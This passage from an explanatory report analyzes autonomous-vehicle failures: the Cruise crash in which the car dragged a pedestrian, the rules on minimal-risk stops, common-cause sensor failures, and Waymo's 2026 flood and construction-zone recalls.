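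| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane 21.5 feet ahead; braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; its software registers a side impact |
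| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the crash, and its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her. But its software did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, and after the Nissan hit her, the software identified her only intermittently. It last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. After that it detected only that something was in the road ahead, which was enough to make the car brake.

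The software classified the collision using the objects it had been tracking just before impact. By then the woman was so close that the car's own body largely hid her from the lidars, so the software got her position wrong and mistook a frontal collision for a side impact. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that this mistake led the car to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car's estimate of its own location was also wrong, and Koopman mentions a mapping error that contributed.

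The car began to pull over a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and it reached 7.7 miles per hour. Throughout the pullover, a wide-angle camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so in ISO 21448's terms this was a performance limitation. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have stopped to investigate.

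The car was already stationary when its software triggered a minimal-risk maneuver, and it would have done far less harm by staying there. The maneuver depended on the pedestrian's location, but the system had just lost track of her. Because the fallback used the same description of the scene as ordinary driving, it was almost certain to fail to account for her too. When the failures of two safeguards have a correlation close to 1, the second provides almost no protection when the first fails.

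The car stopped dragging the person when it detected wheel slip. The software had detected only that the car was not moving as commanded, not that a person was underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Wheel speed is a crude measurement, but it was useful here because it did not depend on the cameras and lidars.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the collision detection software could make a car try to pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was, for instance when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path.

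Koopman recommends that, after a collision, a car locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. In this case, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Waiting in traffic is also dangerous. Using the invented figures above, a 30-second wait in a freeway lane exposes the car to about eight vehicles and a crash risk of 0.08%, while the risk on a city street is negligible. A short wait therefore seems well worth the risk, though half an hour on a freeway would not be.

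Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic encouraged the company to make them move quickly. This is plausible but unproven. He also advises readers to assume that both investigations present Cruise as favorably as possible, since the company commissioned them to regain trust. Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places.

### What the rules require

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A new UN regulation takes effect only after a notice period of at least six months, so this one, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026.

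The regulation uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition." GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal for the accompanying guidance. According to the proposal, the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how, or where it should end up. The vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

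SAE International commented on this part of the package in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), it holds that a system without a human fallback user must meet the same standard as one with such a user, which is to aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD. In a second comment, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out that manufacturers need not report a failed fallback if the car stops in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define, or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way.

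That leaves Smith's problem largely unsolved. The Cruise car eventually reached a stable stop, so under this reading its fallback would not count as a failure, and regulators would have to learn about the dragging from collision reports.

Much will depend on how strictly authorities assess each manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces official minutes in which a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. This approach suits minimal-risk stops because the best way to stop varies with the road, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what a given car must be able to do.

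ISO sets the test methods for the maneuver itself. ISO (2024) published ISO 23793-1, the first part of a standard on minimal-risk maneuvers for Levels 3 to 5. It does not cover the reliability of the electronics, which falls under ISO 26262. ISO also publishes SAE International's definitions as a joint document, which it lists as due for revision, so the wording of "minimal risk condition" may change again.

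*Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, defines an autonomous vehicle by SAE International's Levels 3 to 5. It incorporates the 2021 SAE standard "as may be revised," so a new wording of the standard could affect California law. Under this definition, a car deployed as Level 4 must be able to reach a minimal-risk condition by itself, though that term is vague. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case that covers both malfunctions and performance limitations.

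Other California requirements cover what happens once a car has stopped. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. The emergency-response provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). A quick answer can matter during a rescue. After the Cruise collision, emergency crews used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it in place while they freed the woman.

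Companies applying to deploy Level 4 cars in California must also report every time a vehicle became immobilized in the previous 12 months. The reports should show how often fallback leaves cars blocking the road. But they could also pressure companies to make their cars clear the lane quickly, and Koopman suspects the same pressure influenced Cruise's design. Regulators would need to read the immobilization reports alongside the collision reports, because a car that waits in its lane after hitting someone may be doing the right thing.

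## Causes that disable or mislead several sensors at once

The Cruise car's fallback failed because it relied on the same description of the scene as its ordinary driving, and the pedestrian was already missing from that description. Sensors can also share weak points. A camera, a lidar and a radar rely on different physics, but they may share a roof rack, a power supply and a clock, and feed networks trained on data from the same streets.

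| Shared part | How it goes wrong | What it affects | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount and housing | A blow bends it; ice or mud covers it | Every sensor on it | Sensors in several places on the body |
| Power, cooling, network | A converter, pump or switch fails | Everything connected to it | Two branches, each with a view in every direction |
| Clock | It drifts or jumps | Time stamps from all sensors | A backup clock in each sensor |
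| Calibration | A bad reference turns all sensors alike | All measured directions | Checks against the car's motion and landmarks |
| Map and position estimate | The map is old or the position is off | Which lane each object seems to be in | Obstacle detection that needs no map |
| Training data and labels | An object is missing or mislabeled | Every network trained on them | Separate data and separate labeling |
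| Fusion network | It has learned an error, or an update adds one | The whole combined description | A separate check on each sensor's data |

### Mounts, power and wiring

Mounting several sensors on one rack keeps them aligned with one another when the car's body flexes, but one blow from a low branch can turn them all. Tian and colleagues simulated rough roads that turned and shifted both the camera and the lidar of an Apollo car, which led to violations in 95.9 of 100 scenarios. Turning the lidar alone had led to violations in 95, so the camera's misalignment made almost no difference to Apollo, which measures distance mainly with the lidar. A shared mount is a greater risk for a car that can drive on either sensor, because one blow can misalign both the sensor in use and its backup.

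A night of freezing rain can cover every sensor window on the front of a car. Ice blocks cameras and lidars, but sources disagree about radar. The 2021 categorization of influences on radar reported no effect from a layer of ice, while Possenti and colleagues list ice among the faults that affect all three kinds of sensor. Both may be right, because melting ice is partly water, which weakens radio waves much more than ice does. Cleaning systems can also fail for every sensor at once if all the nozzles draw on one tank and the fluid freezes.

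A shared power supply can greatly increase the risk of losing several sensors at once, even if it is very reliable. If a forward-facing camera, lidar and radar each fail on one trip in 10,000, and fail independently, the car loses its whole forward view on one trip in a trillion. If all three share a single power converter that fails on one trip in a million, the car loses its forward view a million times more often, because one converter failure disables all three sensors. This happens even though the converter is a hundred times more reliable than any of the sensors. Moving the radar to a second converter reduces the rate to about one trip in 10 billion.

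The same arithmetic applies to a coolant pump or a network switch. How designers divide the sensors between branches also matters. If one branch feeds all the front sensors and the other all the rear ones, a single failure can still remove the car's entire forward view.

### Clock and alignment errors

Small errors in timing or alignment displace objects by distances that matter in traffic:

| Error | Situation | Displacement |
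|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned by 0.5° | Object 20 m away | 0.17 m sideways |
| Sensor turned by 0.5° | Object 100 m away | 0.9 m sideways |
| Time stamp wrong by 50 ms | Car at 25 m/s, stationary object ahead | 1.25 m in distance |
| Time stamp wrong by 50 ms | Car and oncoming car both at 25 m/s | 2.5 m in distance |
| Time stamp wrong by 50 ms | Car turning at 20° per second, object 30 m away | 0.5 m sideways |

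A car 1.8 meters wide, centered in a 3.6-meter lane, has 0.9 meters of room on each side. A rotation of half a degree can therefore make such a car, 100 meters ahead in the next lane, appear to touch the lane line.

Software can detect a single misaligned sensor by comparing it with the others, but this comparison does not reveal an error that all the sensors share. For example, if a workshop aligns every sensor to a target that is half a degree out of position, they will all show the car ahead in the same wrong place. Detecting the error takes an outside reference, such as mapped lampposts or the direction in which stationary objects appear to move as the car drives straight.

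When the sensors follow one clock and the computer that tracks the car's own motion follows another, a difference between the clocks can cause the same error in every sensor's data. If the data seem 50 milliseconds newer than they are, a car traveling at 25 meters per second will place a stopped truck 1.25 meters too far away, whichever sensor detects it. If every clock in the car runs late by the same 50 milliseconds, no harm follows, because the software uses only the differences between times.

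A sudden clock jump can be worse. Suppose the software discards any data more than 0.2 seconds old, and its clock leaps ahead by a second. The software then discards good data from every sensor, and the car cannot detect its surroundings even though the sensors still work. An inexpensive safeguard is to let each sensor keep its own time for a while. A quartz oscillator that is off by 20 parts per million drifts by only 0.4 milliseconds during a 20-second pullover. A car moving at 25 meters per second travels one centimeter in that time.

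Majority voting among redundant sensors fails when most of them are wrong in the same way. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) analyzes a power-steering unit with three redundant sensors. The unit can always detect a sensor that shuts down, but a sensor that drifts keeps supplying plausible values, and two drifting sensors outvote the good one. The model assumes this happens whenever any two sensors drift. In practice they have to drift in roughly the same way to agree, which is much more likely if one cause affects both. Possenti and colleagues list temperature-induced calibration drift for both lidar and radar. Heat on a vehicle's roof could conceivably make both drift in agreement, so that the software rejects a correct camera reading.

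### Maps, training data and the fusion network

A car can measure the distance to an obstacle without a map, but it often needs one to tell whether the obstacle is in its lane. If the car's estimate of its own position is off by half a meter, every other vehicle appears shifted by half a meter relative to the mapped lanes, whichever sensor detected it.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's Level 3 system, contains a simplified design with this kind of dependence. Radar, camera and lidar have separate channels, and the car brakes if two of the three request it. But all three channels depend on estimates of the lane's position and the car's speed. For simplicity, the paper ignores errors in both estimates, noting that the lane estimate is itself redundant because it combines a camera with map and satellite-positioning data. That is reasonable for a teaching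 example, but both estimates would be among the first things to check in a real analysis.

In the same example, developers train the three channels on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely, and they also check the training tools for errors. In the network experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, however, errors stayed correlated even with separate training data. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more.

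Using separate datasets helps least with the rarest objects. Suppose an object turns up once in 10 million kilometers and each dataset covers 1 million. A given dataset has a 90% chance of not containing it, and the chance that neither of two datasets contains it is 82%. Labeling can also undo the separation. If annotators mark objects in the lidar points and software copies the marks onto the camera images, an object with too few lidar points goes unmarked in both. The camera network then learns to treat it as background, even if it is plainly visible in the image. Labeling some of the images without the lidar data would avoid this.

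All the sensors share a fusion network by design. In tests by Park and colleagues, useless camera data cut one detector's score by a third, although its lidar and radar data were unchanged. A bad software update can affect every sensor's contribution in every car in the fleet on the same day. Releasing updates to a few cars first limits the damage to the fleet but does not protect the cars that get the update early.

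### Faults that fusion cannot correct by reweighting

Possenti and colleagues argue that fusion software often assumes, without saying so, that the sensors degrade independently and that their measurements are consistent with each other. They accept that these assumptions work reasonably well when the sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring distances. The camera image is obviously bad, so the software can give it less weight.

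Reducing the weight given to unreliable sensors can fail for three kinds of fault. Software faults, such as frozen frames and delays, corrupt the data before fusion, so the fusion program receives a clear picture from the wrong moment. Calibration faults displace everything a sensor measures while the sensor still appears healthy. Adjusting the weights cannot correct this, because the data are sharp and complete and show no sign of being unreliable. In the third kind, an internal defect interacts with the surroundings. For example, a fine crack in a lens may do little harm until moisture condenses in it. The resulting blur and glare can look like a normal feature of a cluttered scene, and a monitor designed for one fault at a time may miss the problem.

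The argument is stronger on the second assumption than on the first. Possenti and colleagues list misalignment, wrong time stamps and lost data packets as faults that affect all three kinds of sensor. Each kind can have these faults, but a single event need not cause them in all three. A crash in the camera's driver program does not crash the lidar's unless the two share a computer or a faulty update. Such faults defeat fusion because they are hard to notice, and they become correlated only through shared parts like those in the table.

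The cracked lens is a better example of real correlation. The cold, damp weather that fogs the crack may also bring the fog that weakens the lidar, so a camera that has worked for months can fail when the car needs it most. Nobody seems to know how common this is. Possenti and colleagues derived the combinations by reasoning from single faults and give no rates.

### Objects that are hard for every sensor

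An object can itself cause several sensors to miss it, even when every part works and the air is clear. BMW's framework gives the example of stationary objects, which both radar and lidar software sometimes have difficulty distinguishing from the background. This makes it more likely that both miss the same object.

Radar and lidar can both miss a stopped car. Radar is good at separating objects by speed, but a stopped car has the same speed as the guardrail, the road signs and the road. In lidar data, a moving car stands out because its points change position between scans, but a stopped one can blend into the barrier behind it. If both sensors miss the car, a vehicle with the two-of-three design will not brake, even if the camera has detected it.

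Low objects are hard for lidar, cameras and radar to detect. The research car that recorded Possenti and colleagues' sample data has a lidar that measures every 0.1 degrees vertically and 0.2 degrees horizontally. At 100 meters, its points are 17 centimeters apart vertically and 35 horizontally, so a strip of tire tread 15 centimeters high and 60 wide would return at most two points and possibly none. In the car's 5-megapixel camera, the strip would be about 2 pixels high and 9 wide. Rubber also reflects radio waves weakly, and the radar receives echoes from the surrounding road. A car traveling at 30 meters per second needs 90 meters to brake firmly to a stop, so if the tread is 100 meters away, the car has a third of a second to identify it. The Ojai's cameras have much higher resolution, which gives it more time, but low objects are still difficult for all three sensors.

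Thin objects, such as a chain across a driveway, can fall between the rows of lidar points and be narrower than a camera pixel. Dark objects give a camera little contrast at night and usually return little of the lidar's light, although some fabrics that look black reflect infrared quite well. Because the echo weakens with the square of the distance, a lidar can detect an object that reflects a tenth as much light as another only about a third as far away. Color doesn't affect radar, which may be the only sensor that detects a dark object in time.

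Rare objects can go unrecognized even when the sensors detect them clearly. An overturned trailer returns thousands of lidar points and fills much of the camera image, but networks trained only on upright trailers may not recognize it in either the lidar data or the image.

Ordinary testing can easily overlook such shared misses. In an invented example from BMW's framework, three channels miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. To allow cautiously for limited data, the calculation adds one miss to each count and two to the number of encounters. If the channels are independent, the two-of-three vote then fails about once in 90,000 encounters. If a shared cause also made two channels miss together once in 40,000 encounters, the vote would fail more than three times as often, but a test of 1,000 encounters would have only a 2.5% chance of including even one such case.

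Strong light can also impair cameras and lidar together. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, light that overexposed the camera led to violations in 28.1 of 100 scenarios, and light that swamped the lidar's detectors led to violations in 65.7. The researchers then picked violations from simulations in which light impaired both sensors and tried to reproduce them with a real car and a powerful flashlight. They succeeded in 92% of cases, the highest rate for any fault they tried. A flashlight aimed at the sensors is a harsher test than most evening sun, and Apollo did not rely on radar, which light does not affect.

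Researchers have also built objects that mislead cameras and lidar together, as Nascimento and colleagues note.

### How engineers search for shared causes

Part 9 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers dependent failure analysis, in which engineers look for any single event that could make supposedly independent elements fail together. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the engineering software maker Ansys, distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes others to fail.

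A camera and a lidar may share a power converter. If the converter fails, both sensors lose power, which is a common-cause failure. If the lidar's motor short-circuits and pulls the voltage down until the camera restarts, the failure is a cascade. A second converter protects against the common-cause failure, and a fuse protects against the cascade. If both sensors can draw on both converters, losing one converter does no harm, but without good fuses a single short circuit can pull down the voltage of both converters.

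The standard's terms reflect this difference. Elements have "freedom from interference" if no failure can cascade between them in a way that violates a safety requirement, while "independence" also rules out common causes. exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms* attributes some of the confusion over such terms to people using their everyday meanings.

Engineers usually use a checklist to look for these causes. *DFA failure initiators*, from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, starts with shared resources. It also specifies that a trustworthy safety-related message has not been corrupted, repeated, lost or delayed, and has the right sender and address.

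Software can then calculate the effect of the listed causes. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a program in which an engineer defines a common cause, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and throws debris into several components, and specifies whether the resulting faults occur together or one after another. The program builds a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to a hazard, and computes the hazard's probability. It treats faults as independent unless the engineer has tied them to a common cause, so the computed probability is too low if the engineer forgets one.

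Ferreira and Fallahi warn of a similar trap in their own model. They combine the performance scores of overlapping sensors with the formula

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

where each q is one sensor's score. This looks exactly like the product rule for independent failures. They stress that it is only a way of adding up partial abilities, and that common causes need separate modeling.

### Why the method suits wiring better than learned software

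An engineer can use the wiring diagram to trace each cable from the battery to the sensor, find every part shared by two supposedly separate paths, and replace that part or add a fuse. The list of parts is finite, and databases give failure rates for many of them.

Engineers have no comparable drawing of what two neural networks have in common. Both networks may have learned that pedestrians are upright, but engineers could not trace this shared assumption to a component. ISO also states that this part of the standard does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. BMW goes further in its framework and objects to the standard's general approach of resolving every error that engineers find. It gives the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 meters with a distance error of at most 1 meter. No current perception system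 can meet this requirement every time, so thorough testing will always find violations.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that the standard's failure analyses still apply to machine learning. Faults specific to machine learning, such as those in the training set or the learning algorithm, can only make a component give a wrong output for some input, which is also how most conventional software fails. This argument is convincing for a single component. It helps much less with two, because knowing what a wrong output looks like doesn't show whether both components will be wrong on the same input.

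The standard allows designers to split a safety requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a less demanding level, provided the elements are sufficiently independent. In the example in BMW's framework, all three sensor channels keep the original level because the standard also requires each channel to meet the original requirement by itself, which no single channel can do.

For perception, the framework replaces the checklist with "dependent performance analysis". Experts draw a network of causes and effects, estimate from data how each condition changes each sensor's detection distance, and simulate the whole network. In one example, rain shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery.

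Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and a car drives at 60 kilometers per hour. It needs 43 meters to stop on a dry road and 64 on a wet one. It detects obstacles at 80 meters in dry weather and 60 in rain. Either the shorter detection range or the longer stopping distance would be harmless alone, because the car could still stop before reaching an obstacle it had just detected. An analyst who treats detection and grip as independent would calculate that both are bad 1% of the time. But rain worsens both at once, so 10% of the time the car cannot stop before reaching an obstacle it has just detected.

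Well-planned experiments are needed to find the relevant conditions. The framework includes a comparison of two plans for testing how four conditions affect detection distance, using artificial data with a known answer. Changing one condition at a time, in 100 runs, did not reveal any effect of the other vehicle's angle, because in those data the angle matters only at higher speed. Testing all 16 combinations of the conditions revealed the effect in 96 runs. The framework's guidance is to keep a weak influence in the model if it affects several sensors, because a small effect on each can add up to a large effect on the chance that they all fail. Neither plan can test a condition that the experts left off their list.

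### What diversity and separation do remove

Sensors that work on different physical principles avoid many shared causes of failure. Darkness leaves lidar and radar working, interference from another car's radar leaves cameras and lidar working, and a camera's color fault affects neither lidar nor radar. In tests by Tian and colleagues, about half of the 16 camera faults rarely led to a violation. Dust on the lens caused violations in 1.8 of 100 scenarios and ice in 2.7. The researchers credit the lidar with compensating for the camera.

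BMW's framework distinguishes between shared causes of hardware and software faults, which technical measures can often deal with, and shared causes of poor sensing, which designers can reduce but usually not eliminate. Dealing with the first kind takes money, space and care. Giving the radar its own converter and cable, for example, removes those parts as a shared cause of failure in all weather and on all roads.

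The shared causes that remain limit the benefit of eliminating others. Suppose shared causes take away a car's entire forward view on one trip in 100,000, and 80% of those cases come from mounts, power and wiring. Eliminating all of those would reduce the rate to one trip in 500,000. Additional cables and converters would not lower it further, because the remaining cases come from conditions such as heavy snow, which degrades all three kinds of sensor, and from objects that none of the networks has learned to recognize.

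## Safeguards beyond the sensors, and hazards that were seen but not avoided

Separate cables and power converters do not help when a car detects a hazard and drives into it anyway, or when none of its networks recognizes what the sensors have picked up. Waymo has four other safeguards that might help, though each depends partly on the system it is supposed to back up: an onboard check of every planned path, remote staff, map updates, and limits on where and when the fleet may drive.

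| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it shares with the layers before it |
|---|---|---|
| Path check | A path that would hit a detected object, break a traffic law or exceed the tires' grip | The fused description of the scene |
| Remote assistance | A scene that the car itself finds unclear | The car's cameras and its decision to ask |
| Map updates | Closures and hazards known before the car arrives | Reports from the same fleet's sensors |
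| Operating limits | Roads and weather that the cars handle badly | The company's judgment of what its cars can handle |

### What the path check can and cannot catch

Waymo calls the path check an independent validation layer and a "hard backstop." This separate AI-based system checks each path the driving software proposes against traffic law and the limits of physics. For example, taking a bend with a radius of 50 meters at 20 meters per second requires a sideways acceleration of 8 meters per second squared, which is more than tires can usually provide on a wet road. The check can reject that path without any data on other traffic. It can also reject a path that would clip a parked van, but only if it has the van's position.

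That information seems to come from the same source as the path. Waymo explains that the objects and road layout in its fused description allow the car to validate paths while driving. The part of the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. If a pedestrian is missing from the description, both the planner and the check will treat a path through the pedestrian as clear. "Independent" therefore probably refers to how the check judges a path. Waymo does not describe a second perception system for the check.

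A short calculation gives the cost of this shared input. Let u be the fraction of dangerous paths that result from perception errors, and c the fraction of the others that the check catches. If the check misses every perception error, the fraction of dangerous paths that get through is

u + (1 − u)(1 − c)

With u = 20% and c = 99%, about 21% of errors get through, so the check makes the car roughly five times safer. If it could also catch 99% of the perception errors, it would make the car a hundred times safer. Raising c above 99% would barely help, just as adding channels does little once shared causes dominate.

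Some perception errors leave traces that a check could use. A pedestrian whom the car has tracked for half a minute should not disappear from the middle of the road, so a check could reject any path through that spot until the sensors have positively confirmed that it is empty. Such a rule might have helped in the Cruise collision, where the software lost track of a woman it had been following. A check could also look for solid lidar echoes in the car's path without trying to identify what produced them. BMW's Level 3 system does something similar by deriving a separate safety constraint from each sensor channel. Both methods bring back the problem of false alarms, since road spray also returns lidar echoes, and neither would help with an object that no sensor detected.

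A check also needs a rule that forbids the unsafe action the car is about to take. Without one, it won't prevent the action even if it has a perfect description of the scene. Several of Waymo's recalls seem to have involved a missing rule.

### What remote staff add

Waymo says its remote staff can suggest maneuvers but cannot drive its cars. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the company said this to correct a passenger's account of a customer service agent manually reversing a stuck robotaxi out of a flooded parking lot.

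A remote assistant who looks at the vehicle's camera images can give a useful second opinion, because people and neural networks tend to make different mistakes. Someone who sees a half-submerged car ahead knows at once that the water is deep. But the assistant depends on the same cameras as the vehicle, so remote assistance adds diversity in how the scene is interpreted but very little in how it is sensed. It also needs a working data link.

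The bigger limitation is that the car usually has to request help, and nothing prompts a request when its software has high confidence in a wrong description of the scene. Remote workers also need time to understand what is happening. At 40 miles per hour a car covers about 180 meters in ten seconds, so a worker who needs that long can help only a car that has already stopped or nearly stopped. Remote assistance is therefore good for freeing stuck cars but much less useful for preventing collisions.

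### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." Claims Journal (2026) reported that the water swept the car into a creek.

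Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, and on April 24 its Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The report describes a narrow defect in which cars on faster roads might slow down for a lane with potentially impassable water but not stop.

So this was not a failure of detection in the ordinary sense. A car can recognize a hazard and still drive into it if it misjudges the harm. The decision rule for pausing a fleet also applies here. The car should stop if the probability q that the water is too deep exceeds S/W, where S is the harm of stopping on the road and W is the harm of driving into deep water. If driving into deep water is 100 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop whenever q exceeds 1%. If its software rates W ten times too low, it will stop only when q exceeds 10%, and a car that estimates q at 5% will slow down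 and carry on. Waymo has not published the rule its software followed. Stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, which might explain why the defect affected only such roads.

Better information about the water's depth would help, because q would then be close to either 0 or 1. But cameras, lidar and radar mostly sense the surface of muddy water, so using all three provides little protection here. A detailed map that records the height of the road might help more. If the car detects the water's edge 60 centimeters above the lowest part of the dip, the water is about 60 centimeters deep at its deepest point. This estimate works only if the water's surface is level and the flood has not washed the road away. The US National Weather Service warns that 30 centimeters of rushing water can carry away most cars.

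### A remedy that depends on the forecast

Waymo's interim remedy for the flood defect was to keep its cars away from floods by tightening its weather-related limits and changing its maps to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which the company was still developing.

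These limits were a sensible first step because Waymo could apply them within hours. But they protect the car only if somebody predicts the flood, and they do not change what the car does when it reaches floodwater.

In May, a Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood alert. Claims Journal reports that the company monitors these alerts to guide its plans. Waymo blamed the "unpredicted and rapid nature of this storm" and said the alerts were only one of its inputs. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main, and got no answer.

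The passenger whose car had backed out of the parking lot said that about 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, and stopped for five to ten minutes. The car's fallback had taken it into the first flood, when it tried to pull over for safety. One passenger's memory of a frightening ride is weak evidence about speed, but her account illustrates that freeing a car does not correct the faulty decision-making that led it into the water.

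### The utility pole in Phoenix

Waymo had already recalled cars for underestimating the danger of an object they had detected. In May 2024, an empty Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles per hour, and the company recalled 672 vehicles the next month.

According to Waymo's recall filing, such a crash required the pole to be within the boundaries of the road and in the car's intended path, with no hard edge, such as a curb, marked on the map between the pole and the driving surface. The perception software also had to assign the pole a low "damage score."

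The score seems to have served as W in the decision rule. A car can reasonably drive over a plastic bag to avoid braking hard, so its software has to estimate how much harm hitting each object would do. If the estimate for a pole is far too low, detecting the pole with a second or third sensor does not help. A path check that relied on the same score would presumably also approve the path.

This case also shows how layers can fail together without sharing a component. Either a hard edge on the map or a correct score would have been enough to keep the car away from the pole, but the map lacked the edge and the score was wrong. Waymo fixed both, with software that raised the score and a map update that added the edges.

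### Closed freeway lanes

The longest series of failures involved freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's chronology for the first recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) report the main points of the filing for the second.

| 2026 | Event |
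|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Its Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 | Waymo starts installing new software |
| June 25 | It begins to resume freeway driving; all the driverless cars have the software by June 29 |
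| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 6 | Another software update |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

According to the first filing, cars drove at speed in construction zones sometimes because the software failed to recognize the zone and sometimes because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Only the first cause is a perception error. In the second case, a car might detect the cones and still cross the line they form because it is steering away from another hazard.

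A path check would have difficulty with either. Freeway cones can stand far enough apart for a car to drive between them without hitting any, so the path would pass a collision test. A test against traffic law would reject the path only if the scene description marked the lane as closed. The reported details don't mention the path check, but Waymo says the check monitors every path, so it presumably accepted these.

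Map updates should catch planned closures much more reliably than unplanned ones, because the road authority knows about planned closures days ahead. In Phoenix, however, map updates did not keep the cars out of pre-planned construction zones. Waymo then improved how it learns of closures. Unplanned closures reach the map only if someone reports them. If the reports come from the fleet's own sensors, a car that does not recognize a construction zone cannot warn the cars behind it, so the map misses the zone for the same reason the car did.

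Even a good report of a new road closure takes time to reach the map. If it takes ten minutes and a robotaxi passes that spot every two minutes, about five robotaxis will reach the closure before the map shows it.

The June software improved cone detection and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Both measures work after the first mistake, as a further layer of safeguards should, and reduce the danger to road workers even if the software cannot identify how the car got there.

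The first remedy did not stop the entries. The second filing lists eleven between October 1 and November 9, after every driverless car had received that remedy. It is impossible to tell whether the remedy reduced the rate without the number of freeway miles driven before and after June.

The sources give different dates for the last three cars. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the entry of three cars on Highway 101 to November 5, before the November 6 software update. The recall filing dates an entry by three cars to November 9. These are probably the same event, and the later date seems more likely because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) also places the Highway 101 entry in the second week of November. If so, the cars entered the closed lanes three days after an update meant to reduce that risk.

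### California's freeway restriction

The California DMV modified Waymo's permit on November 11 and announced the decision on November 17. It called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in which a Waymo tried to get past a rolling roadblock that the Highway Patrol was using to slow traffic. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. The software may have treated the police cars as slow vehicles to overtake, though no official account has confirmed this.

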